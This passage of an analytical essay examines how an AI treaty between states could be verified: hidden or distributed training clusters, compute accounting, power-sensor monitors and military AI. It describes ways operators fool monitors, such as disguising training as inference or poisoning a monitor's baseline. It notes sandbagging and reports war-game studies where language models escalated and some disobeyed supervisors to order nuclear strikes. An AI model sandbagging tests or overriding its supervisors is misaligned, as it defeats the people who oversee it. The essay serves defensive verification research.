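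In one of the few detailed studies of concealment, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train AI with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a data center on the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But those servers had no AI chips, and nobody could repair them without raising the whole capsule. A large training run needs constant repairs to the connections between chips. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could manage it, and that a state would more likely choose an underground or disguised site on land.

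They also found that an underwater site would be easiest to detect before it began operating. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Construction also makes sites on land easier to detect. The MIRI draft therefore proposes that governments start gathering intelligence before an agreement takes effect, when states have less reason to hide what they are building.

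The estimates suggest that a capable state could probably hide a few thousand chips and would struggle to hide 100,000. The published evidence is too thin to say whether it could hide a cluster between those sizes. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 Pro each took only about 2,000 chips, so a cluster small enough to hide can already produce a strong model.

### What a hidden cluster could do

A cluster of 10,000 chips is worth hiding only if it can do something important before someone finds it. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and achieves 35 percent of that in practice. In a year of about 31.6 million seconds, the cluster delivers

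10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 4.5 years, but less than six months with 100,000 chips.

The small cluster benefits from better methods, however. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, Grok 4's capability comes within one year's output of 10,000 chips after

ln(4.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.4 years

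At sixfold a year, the wait is about 10 months.

| Chips | Time for a Grok 4-sized run today | Wait until one year is enough, at 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 years | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,000 | 45 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | 4.5 years | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 5.4 months | None | None |

A state with 10,000 chips would therefore do better to wait 1.4 years and train for one than to start immediately and train for 4.5. Rahman uses a general version of this argument to estimate the longest training run worth attempting:

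T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months, because a longer run would produce a worse result than one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would lower all three rates, with software efficiency growing by 50 percent a year, which would raise T to about two years.

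Slower progress would help the inspectors more than the cheat. If progress slowed to 50 percent a year, the wait for the 10,000-chip cluster would grow from 1.4 years to 3.7. An agreement that also succeeded in restraining research into better methods would make small clusters take longer to matter.

Time also increases the risk of discovery. If outsiders had a one-in-five chance of finding the cluster each year, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding it within 4.5 years. A cluster of 100,000 would finish in less than half a year, but it would be much easier to notice while it ran.

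The calculation leaves out several things that would slow a secret project. It assumes that the chips never stop and that the developer succeeds on the first attempt, but even a follower has to run some experiments. A secret project also needs data and skilled people, and it would benefit from improvements made elsewhere only if it learned of them.

Other omissions make the threat look smaller than it is. Using 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did, could in theory double the chips' output. The state might also start with an open or stolen model and use the hidden chips only to adapt it or run many copies. An agreement may also set its limit well below the compute used to train Grok 4, as the MIRI draft does by banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions used here, 10,000 chips would pass that limit in just over three days and 1,000 chips in about a month, so inspectors enforcing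 it would have to find clusters that satellites generally miss.

### Training across many sites

The cases considered so far involve hidden chips in a single building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites far apart. In decentralized training, volunteers contribute chips over the internet and nobody is in charge. Large developers already use distributed training. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues expect the practice to spread because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

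Each site or group of sites trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies regularly combine what they have learned. Normally they do this after every training step, which requires extremely fast connections. In 2023, researchers published DiLoCo, a method that lets each copy take many steps (for example, 50) before it communicates. Related methods have cut communication by as much as 500-fold.

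The copies drift apart between these exchanges, so some of the work is wasted. Rahman's model expresses this as

useful compute = total compute × η

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that generally falls as the number of copies grows.

The largest run of this kind is still small by frontier standards. By mid-2025, startups had trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, but these did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size. In 2026 a project called Covenant-72B trained a model with 72 billion weights that matched Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh as much as DeepSeek's V3 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

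Estimates of the penalty depend on the size of the sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000, and suppose that this might cost 30 percent more. That figure is an example of what a state could afford, not a measurement. Rahman looks at much smaller sites connected at ordinary household internet speeds, and estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data center. In his simulation, a run ten times as large requires spending more than a hundred times as much on hardware.

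Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every compute threshold now in law or under discussion while keeping each site too small to register. He is less sure of the exact numbers above 10²⁶ FLOP. He took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion weights, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times as large as some of those tested. Training a frontier model across hundreds of tiny data centers remains a projection, though training across a few large ones is established practice.

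If the projection is right, satellites and power records become much less useful, because no single site is large enough to notice. But the project as a whole leaves more evidence of other kinds, because it needs more chips to do the same work, and more buildings, purchases and technicians. Finding one site may also lead investigators to the rest. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since newer methods allow training to continue when one site drops out.

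He rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his own judgments, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
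| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. The memory limit is his addition to the MIRI draft, which would register clusters by speed alone. A model has to fit in memory while it trains, so a limit on memory would force an evader to train a smaller model or split it across more sites. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

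None of the six gets a high rating against a state. The registry is the most promising, which is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's advice to track the chips. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to remain useful, because the new methods change where chips can be located but don't reduce the number a developer needs.

A decentralized training project that recruits thousands of strangers can hardly stay secret, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large pool of consumer chips. But if the project has no central operator, inspectors who find it will have no one they can order to shut it down.

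## How a US-Chinese limit on large training runs could be checked

After finding every large data center, inspectors still have to learn what each one is used for. Counting the chips is not enough, because the same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one at night.

In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks essay that recounts the test-ban talks of 1963, Daley (2026) describes a simple agreement that raises this problem. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP, and would carry it out only under monitoring. Both could keep building larger models, but each would get warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that did would rather keep its run secret.

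### Checking one declared data center

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which an American executive order temporarily required developers to report training runs, and a Chinese company declares a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. American inspectors would count the chips, then install cameras to make sure that none were removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this could be done immediately. The paper also describes a way to check chips' locations without visits. Servers in several known places send signals to a chip, and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies from somewhere else, so the method probably needs better-protected chips.

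Once they know the number of chips, inspectors can keep accounts of chip time much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium:

unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − what inspectors have confirmed

The site delivers about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at 35 percent of full speed, the same rate assumed for hidden clusters. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 9 percent of this, so inspectors have to account for at least 91 percent of the chips' time. Under the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent.

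These accounts start with the operator's logs, which list every job and include copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. To stop the operator from rewriting the logs later, inspectors can demand a hash of each entry as it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Inspectors can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but if the operator changes a single character, the file no longer matches the hash.

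Inspectors then pick a few stretches of the declared run at random and repeat them. They start from one saved copy of the weights, use the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The operator won't hand its model to a foreign government, so the repeat has to run on computers that both sides trust. AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same inputs, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator might exploit that tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists another unsolved problem, which is that an operator could design code and data specifically to pass a partial check.

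Successfully repeating the declared work shows that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Network monitoring makes secret work harder to use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every data cable into the building. The gateway would hash everything that passed through it and send the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors could later demand the original of any record, to be examined in a secure facility. The chance of catching a false record follows the formula that nuclear inspectors use for containers. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of including a false one, however much traffic the site handles.

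The gateway also changes parts of each message where an operator could hide a signal, such as its exact timing, but it can't remove signals hidden in the text that customers send. It is meant to keep the results of secret training from leaving the building, not to prevent the training itself, and it works only if nobody carries the results out on a disk.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors a cruder method. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer questions in text, which needs little bandwidth, but the slow connections would hinder training across many groups, which normally needs a lot. Inspectors would not have to see any code. However, methods such as DiLoCo allow training with far less communication, so the outside connections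 would have to be very slow.

Chips could also do some of the checking. The newest ones offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on a secret model and learn only the final result. The United Nations brief on verification warns that this protection would probably not hold against every state. China would also have to trust chips from American companies, and software updates cannot fix flaws built into the hardware. The brief reports that expert estimates of what it would take to build hardware checks that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

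Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need almost no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers them the layers governments could set up soonest, but calls their effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A secret run inside a declared data center may need fewer accomplices than a secret data center, since the technicians who replace faulty parts have no reason to know which job the chips are running.

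### What the sensor tests found

Few of these methods have moved beyond the design stage. Sensors that measure a chip's electricity use are further along, partly because a researcher can test one on a single rented chip. An inspector can clamp the sensor around a power cable without having to trust the operator's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly each time the weights are updated.

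Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. The program caught at least 99 percent of attempts using three of these disguises, without prior examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed occasional updates to a small set of added weights into ordinary inference, and the program caught between 48 and 88 percent of those attempts, depending on the model. A rule designed specifically to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

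Inspectors could save the cost of sensors by using the chip's own readings of power, temperature and speed. Rahman and Tajdari tested this method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Gargiulo and Kulp report that its success rate averaged 98 percent across twenty ways of disguising training, but was only 43 percent on the hardest. An operator that controls the software could also fool inspectors by replaying readings from a permitted job.

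A program that learns from examples of cheating may miss new kinds of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by teaching a program only what permitted work looks like and having it flag anything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted into a day of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

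The monitor's weak point was the original recording of permitted work. In one trial, Kimpson taught the program one kind of permitted work but set the alarm's sensitivity using a second kind as well. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could cause the same failure by secretly training a model while inspectors made the recording. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training on the chip, which would have exposed the first failure but not the second.

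The two sensor studies each used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights. DeepSeek's V3 has about 4,000 times as many. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier cluster.

Estimating how much hidden work took place is harder than recognizing it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived an upper limit from the energy a machine uses:

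hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, r_hidden is the least that a hidden one might take, and ΔE is the uncertainty about cooling and other overhead. An operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible, let the inspectors allow for the most it might have taken, and use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the chips have left after the declared work.

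On Nvidia's A100, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. An operator could hide at least 0.41 times that maximum by scheduling work so that total energy use stays the same. If inspectors can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059 times the maximum.

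With 100,000 chips running for a year, even 0.059 comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the limit in the example. The figure is an upper bound and comes from an older chip, so it doesn't show that an operator could hide that much. But inspectors could not rule it out from power readings, and would need the network records or the staff to do so.

### Three designs for a whole system

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues after his nuclear study, combines the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors with partial re-running, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to confirm compliance without the others, so the system would still work if one failed.

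*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the pessimistic assumptions that training across many sites loses little efficiency, that methods improve fast, and that a treaty covers even the armed forces' most secret uses of AI. Under its scheme, governments would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centers. A separate data center, which both sides had examined, would then run the checks without revealing secrets to either.

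The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies more on human inspectors. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and larger ones would be illegal.

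| | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Harack and colleagues | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it verifies** | Rules on models, data and code wherever thousands of chips run for months | Rules on any computation in a data center | That no one trains above the limit or does banned research |
| **What governments must build** | Secure chips, network taps, sensors, small trusted clusters | Single-purpose devices and a jointly verified data center | Monitored facilities for nearly all AI chips; later, tamper-resistant chips |
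| **Time needed** | Staff-based layers soon; no date for the hardware | "Within a few years", given serious effort | Sufficient if adopted today, in the authors' view |
| **What it leaves open** | Which technical rules would reduce the danger | Weapons and other mobile devices | Political will, and how long the limits would work |

The designs differ most in how soon they could start and how much access they require. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The MIRI draft relies on such inspections, so it could start soonest but is also the most intrusive, and it acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. The design by Harack and colleagues would expose less, but they rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today and verifiable only after about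 five years of serious effort. If a crisis persuaded Washington and Beijing to sign next year, they would have to rely mainly on people rather than technology.

The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Miles Brundage worked on both the six layers and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and the MIRI draft. The three teams' agreement that verification is achievable partly reflects the views of a small field. None of them had the 2026 sensor results, which support using power sensors as an alarm but show that the sensors can establish little about quantity.

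### Why FLOP is a weaker unit than kilograms

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, which stays roughly constant. If it falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP has to drop to 10²⁴ after 4.2 years to cover the same capability. At sixfold a year, this takes 2.6 years. At the lower limit, inspectors at the example site would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chips' time, up from 91 percent at the start. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the trend could end with one consumer graphics chip being able to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would probably make limits on compute unworkable.

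An agreement might slow the decline. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need compute to develop and test better methods, and that some improvements require training large models. A limit on large runs could therefore hold back some of the progress that undermines it, but researchers could still look for improvements that need only small experiments.

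Developers can also add capability after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes any requirements on inference. It lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model do more computing for each answer. It suggests that with enough repeated attempts and longer reasoning, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Similarly, a stock of low-enriched uranium can become more dangerous after inspectors have counted it, but only if the state has an enrichment plant.

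A training run's FLOP count also doesn't show what the model is for. A large stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a chatbot, a tool for military planners or a model that serves as both. NIPP, an American defense think tank, goes further and says it is a category error to count and cap AI as arms control does with weapons, because it considers AI a general-purpose capability. It thinks the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against a treaty that tries to count "AI", but a weaker one against Daley's agreement, which counts one of those inputs and sets no caps.

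### Lower limits, capability tests and their costs

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to do this quickly and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The United States and China have no common authority that could do the same, so they would have to negotiate each change. They could agree on a yearly reduction in advance, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that they might easily choose the wrong rate. Each reduction would also bring more developers and smaller data centers under the agreement, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

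A second remedy is to test what models can do and apply the strictest rules to the most capable ones. This would catch a small but dangerous model if its developer had declared it. But inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, and the science of testing is young. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, among the open problems. Methods for examining a model's internal workings don't help much yet, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* judges them too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Tests also usually come after training, when someone may already have copied the weights.

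Governments could also monitor inference, but they would need to know about every running copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights inside one closely watched data center, which would rule out open-weight models.

The MIRI draft adds a ban on research that would make powerful models cheaper to train. The ban would directly address the erosion of the limit, but it would require monitoring scientists as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes ways to check such a ban, and warns that governments could misuse these methods and that evaders could learn from their publication.

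For the near term, a compute limit combined with tests of the declared models seems the most workable choice, because a large run is still hard to hide and gives some warning before the model exists. But the parties would have to plan from the beginning for a time when the limit loses its value.

### Monitoring that also reveals secrets

Daley's main objection to all three designs is that the checks could give a rival useful intelligence. To check a declared run, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. These details could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could show the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job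 advertisements and power records, and store them until better AI was available to analyze them.

Better analysis would help inspectors catch violations, but it would also help spies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it raises the chance of detection but may lower the amount of access a state can safely allow. Daley expects a cycle to follow. A government that fears espionage restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand more access, and the first government's fears grow.

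In the test-ban debate, too, how much risk to accept was a political choice. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated the mere possibility as reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret.

The sensor research gives Daley's objection some support, because an inspector's probe could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that most earlier work on the physical signals of chips concerned attacks. Researchers had used these signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even the text that users typed.

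To address this, Daley would require that the inspected state be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would meet part of this requirement. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. A power monitor could likewise keep its recordings in a sealed box and report only alarms, though both sides would have to trust the box.

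These designs limit what a single device discloses, but they do much less to limit what an intelligence agency can infer by combining the number and timing of the reports with its own sources. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and describes the idea that filterability can work against a state as conjecture. His cycle is also a conjecture, since no government has yet tried to monitor another's AI data centers. He recommends that the two countries test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

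### Whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification

If politics decides how much verification is enough, past treaties should show it. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues (published by Uppsala University), scores verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification methods, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, the role of national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the agreement covers.

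| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored on average only 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones. Biological weapons are among the most dangerous, but their treaty scores far below Open Skies, which lets members photograph each other's territory from the air. Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow could each demand as much access as they gave. The Iran deal does not fit this explanation well, since Iran accepted inspections that the other parties did not.

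The team chose the weights behind the scores, in a project that began at a two-day workshop in April 2026, so the exact gap means little. The broad pattern is believable because the differences between individual treaties are so large. For AI, Miars and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events long before they grant deep access to models and training data. A US-Chinese agreement would have the advantage that the two parties are roughly equal. But the treaties at the top of the table dealt with missiles, which inspectors could count without learning what else a country's factories were making.

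### Military data centers

A military data center presents all these difficulties. The armed forces may use the same chips for intelligence analysis, planning and training, and revealing any of these uses could help an enemy. According to the United Nations brief, even a site's location or capacity may be sensitive.

Governments could exempt sensitive sites, but a training run on 10,000 exempt chips could exceed the limit within a year. They could instead promise to do all large training runs elsewhere. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is easier for new buildings than for a commercial cloud that already has military customers. A jointly guarded data center could host the largest military training runs if a government were willing to put some of its most secret work in a building its rival helped secure.

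Requiring slow connections between groups of chips may be more acceptable. Inspectors would examine the cables but not the code, which is narrow access like that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The armed forces could keep using finished models for classified work. A single group of 128 chips could still train a model with about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is far below 10²⁶ but above the MIRI draft's limit. Inspectors would also have to enter the building, so they would learn its location and number of chips.

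The two governments could also exempt a fixed number of chips. On the same assumptions, about 9,000 chips could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and each side might accept that much uncertainty about the other. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the exemption would have to shrink by two-thirds annually to give the same assurance, while armed forces would be asking for more chips.

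## Autonomous drones and the 2026 talks on military AI

Rules for military data centers would cover only part of what armed forces do with AI. An intelligence officer may use a large language model to summarize a thousand reports, and training that model required a very large data center. But a drone may carry a small program that recognizes a truck and steers toward it, and an engineer could train that program on a single chip. Governments discussed weapons like this drone in Geneva in November 2026. In the same week, the American and Chinese presidents talked about human control of AI in general.

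### Large models in military use

Armed forces want large models mainly for planning operations, analyzing intelligence and finding flaws in an enemy's computers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an American plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect the sensors and weapons of all the military services. AI would sort the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One part of the plan links this system to the command of nuclear weapons. Defense contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Several have partnered with AI companies to build frontier models into such tools.

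Governments can buy access to advanced AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened a website that gave its staff of about three million access to Google's Gemini. Some groups use the models without the developer's approval. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organizations. China denied involvement.

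A military can use an open-weight model without signing a contract with the developer or hiding its identity. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They trained the adapted model, ChatBIT, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company could not take back a model it had already published. Within days, Meta announced that American defense agencies could use Llama. A year later, Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model.

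Papers and procurement notices show what an army wants, which may be more than it has in service. But the cost of using ChatBIT was clearly low, because a compressed copy would run on a laptop and someone else had paid for the original training run. A limit on large training runs could delay the next generation of such models, but it would not affect what armies do with those they already have.

### A guidance module for a cheap drone

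Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and cost around $500 each. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred meters, because the drone drops behind trees or hills or because the enemy jams the signal.

A guidance module lets the drone finish the attack without its link to the pilot. The pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the screen. The software records how that part of the image looks, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the center. The pilot still chooses the target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. An engineer can turn the drone into an autonomous weapon by adding a detector, which is a vision model that marks every object it has learned to recognize, and a rule for choosing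 among those objects.

Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets in this way. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, on a Chinese-made board. Russia had obtained the part despite Western sanctions.

Makers rarely publish their vision models, but a free one gives an idea of the size. The smallest version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector released in 2023, has about 3.2 million weights and needs 8.7 billion operations to examine one picture. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per picture. With a standard collection of 118,000 labeled photographs and 300 passes through it, the total is

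3 × 8.7 billion × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took more than 500 million times as much compute as training the detector. At the speed assumed for hidden clusters, one H100 could train the detector in under an hour, though a real run would take longer because training small models uses such chips inefficiently. Even the MIRI draft treaty would not cover this run, because it is far below the draft's lowest threshold and needs only one chip.

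Running the detector takes even less computing power. To process 30 pictures a second, it needs about 0.26 trillion operations a second. An accelerator that plugs into the Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, can do 13 trillion and sold for $70 in 2024. The New York Times reported that year that Ukrainian start-ups were building guidance systems from Raspberry Pis and code found online.

More robust guidance modules are more expensive. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. Each kit combines a small computer with software that can lock on to a target up to a kilometer away. Ukrainian firms, including NORDA Dynamics and The Fourth Law, make competing products.

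Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Taking the middle of each range, and adding Auterion's price to that of a $500 drone, the cost per hit is

without guidance: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300

with guidance: $2,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $2,700

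So the module pays for itself even at $1,500 and also saves pilots' time. But Bondar's percentages come from people close to the Ukrainian programs, not from a controlled trial, and results vary with weather, jamming and the type of target.

Ukraine says it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. By Bondar's count, its forces bought only about 10,000 drones with AI guidance that year, roughly half a percent of the number made. A single order to Auterion for 2025 was more than three times as large. Most of these systems leave the choice of target to the pilot, so these figures are weak evidence of how many fully autonomous weapons either side has used.

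| Barrier | Frontier model | Guidance for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, at a site with about 200,000 H100-equivalents | About 10¹⁸ FLOP for a small detector; runs on a computer costing tens or hundreds of dollars |
| Expertise | Hundreds of credited contributors | A small engineering team |
| Data | Trillions of data points and specially made tasks | About 100,000 labeled pictures to start with, plus combat video |
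| Algorithms | Best methods secret | Free to download |

Good combat video is the hardest of these to get. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, told Reuters in late 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews. An army at peace has nothing comparable, but it could still start with publicly available images and film its own exercises.

### What an inspector would see

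Inspectors have had to tell lookalike weapons apart before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked similar from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors distinguished them with a neutron detector. Plutonium constantly emits neutrons, and some pass through a missile's casing. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they produced different neutron patterns. The Soviet Union could not fake the pattern without rebuilding the front of the missile, and the measurement barely disrupted its operations.

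An inspector who opens a drone and finds only a basic flight controller, which cannot process images, can tell that the drone is remote-controlled. But if two drones each have a camera, a radio and a guidance module, the inspector cannot tell which one waits for a pilot to confirm a target, because the difference may be a single software setting. The radio doesn't prove that a pilot is in control, since an autonomous drone may carry one to send back pictures.

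Reading a drone's code would not be enough to verify compliance, because the owner can change the code after the inspector leaves. Both armies in Ukraine update their drones often to cope with new jamming, so an update is not in itself suspicious. Inspectors would have a similar problem with a headquarters computer, because no outside measurement can show whether it is running a model that drafts reports or one that recommends strikes.

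Even an inspector with full access to a large model would have trouble predicting what it will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. They could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence. In a later study, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Some models disobeyed their supervisor and ordered nuclear strikes.

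A model in a game may behave differently from one in a real headquarters, where officers would also review its advice. But rare failures are a problem for any test. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand runs, the chance that 100 test runs will miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent

An inspector would need about 3,000 test runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and the tests would have to resemble the situation that triggers it. Inspectors who use neutron detectors to look for plutonium don't have this problem, because plutonium emits neutrons at the same rate during an inspection as it does in wartime.

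### Partial answers and their costs

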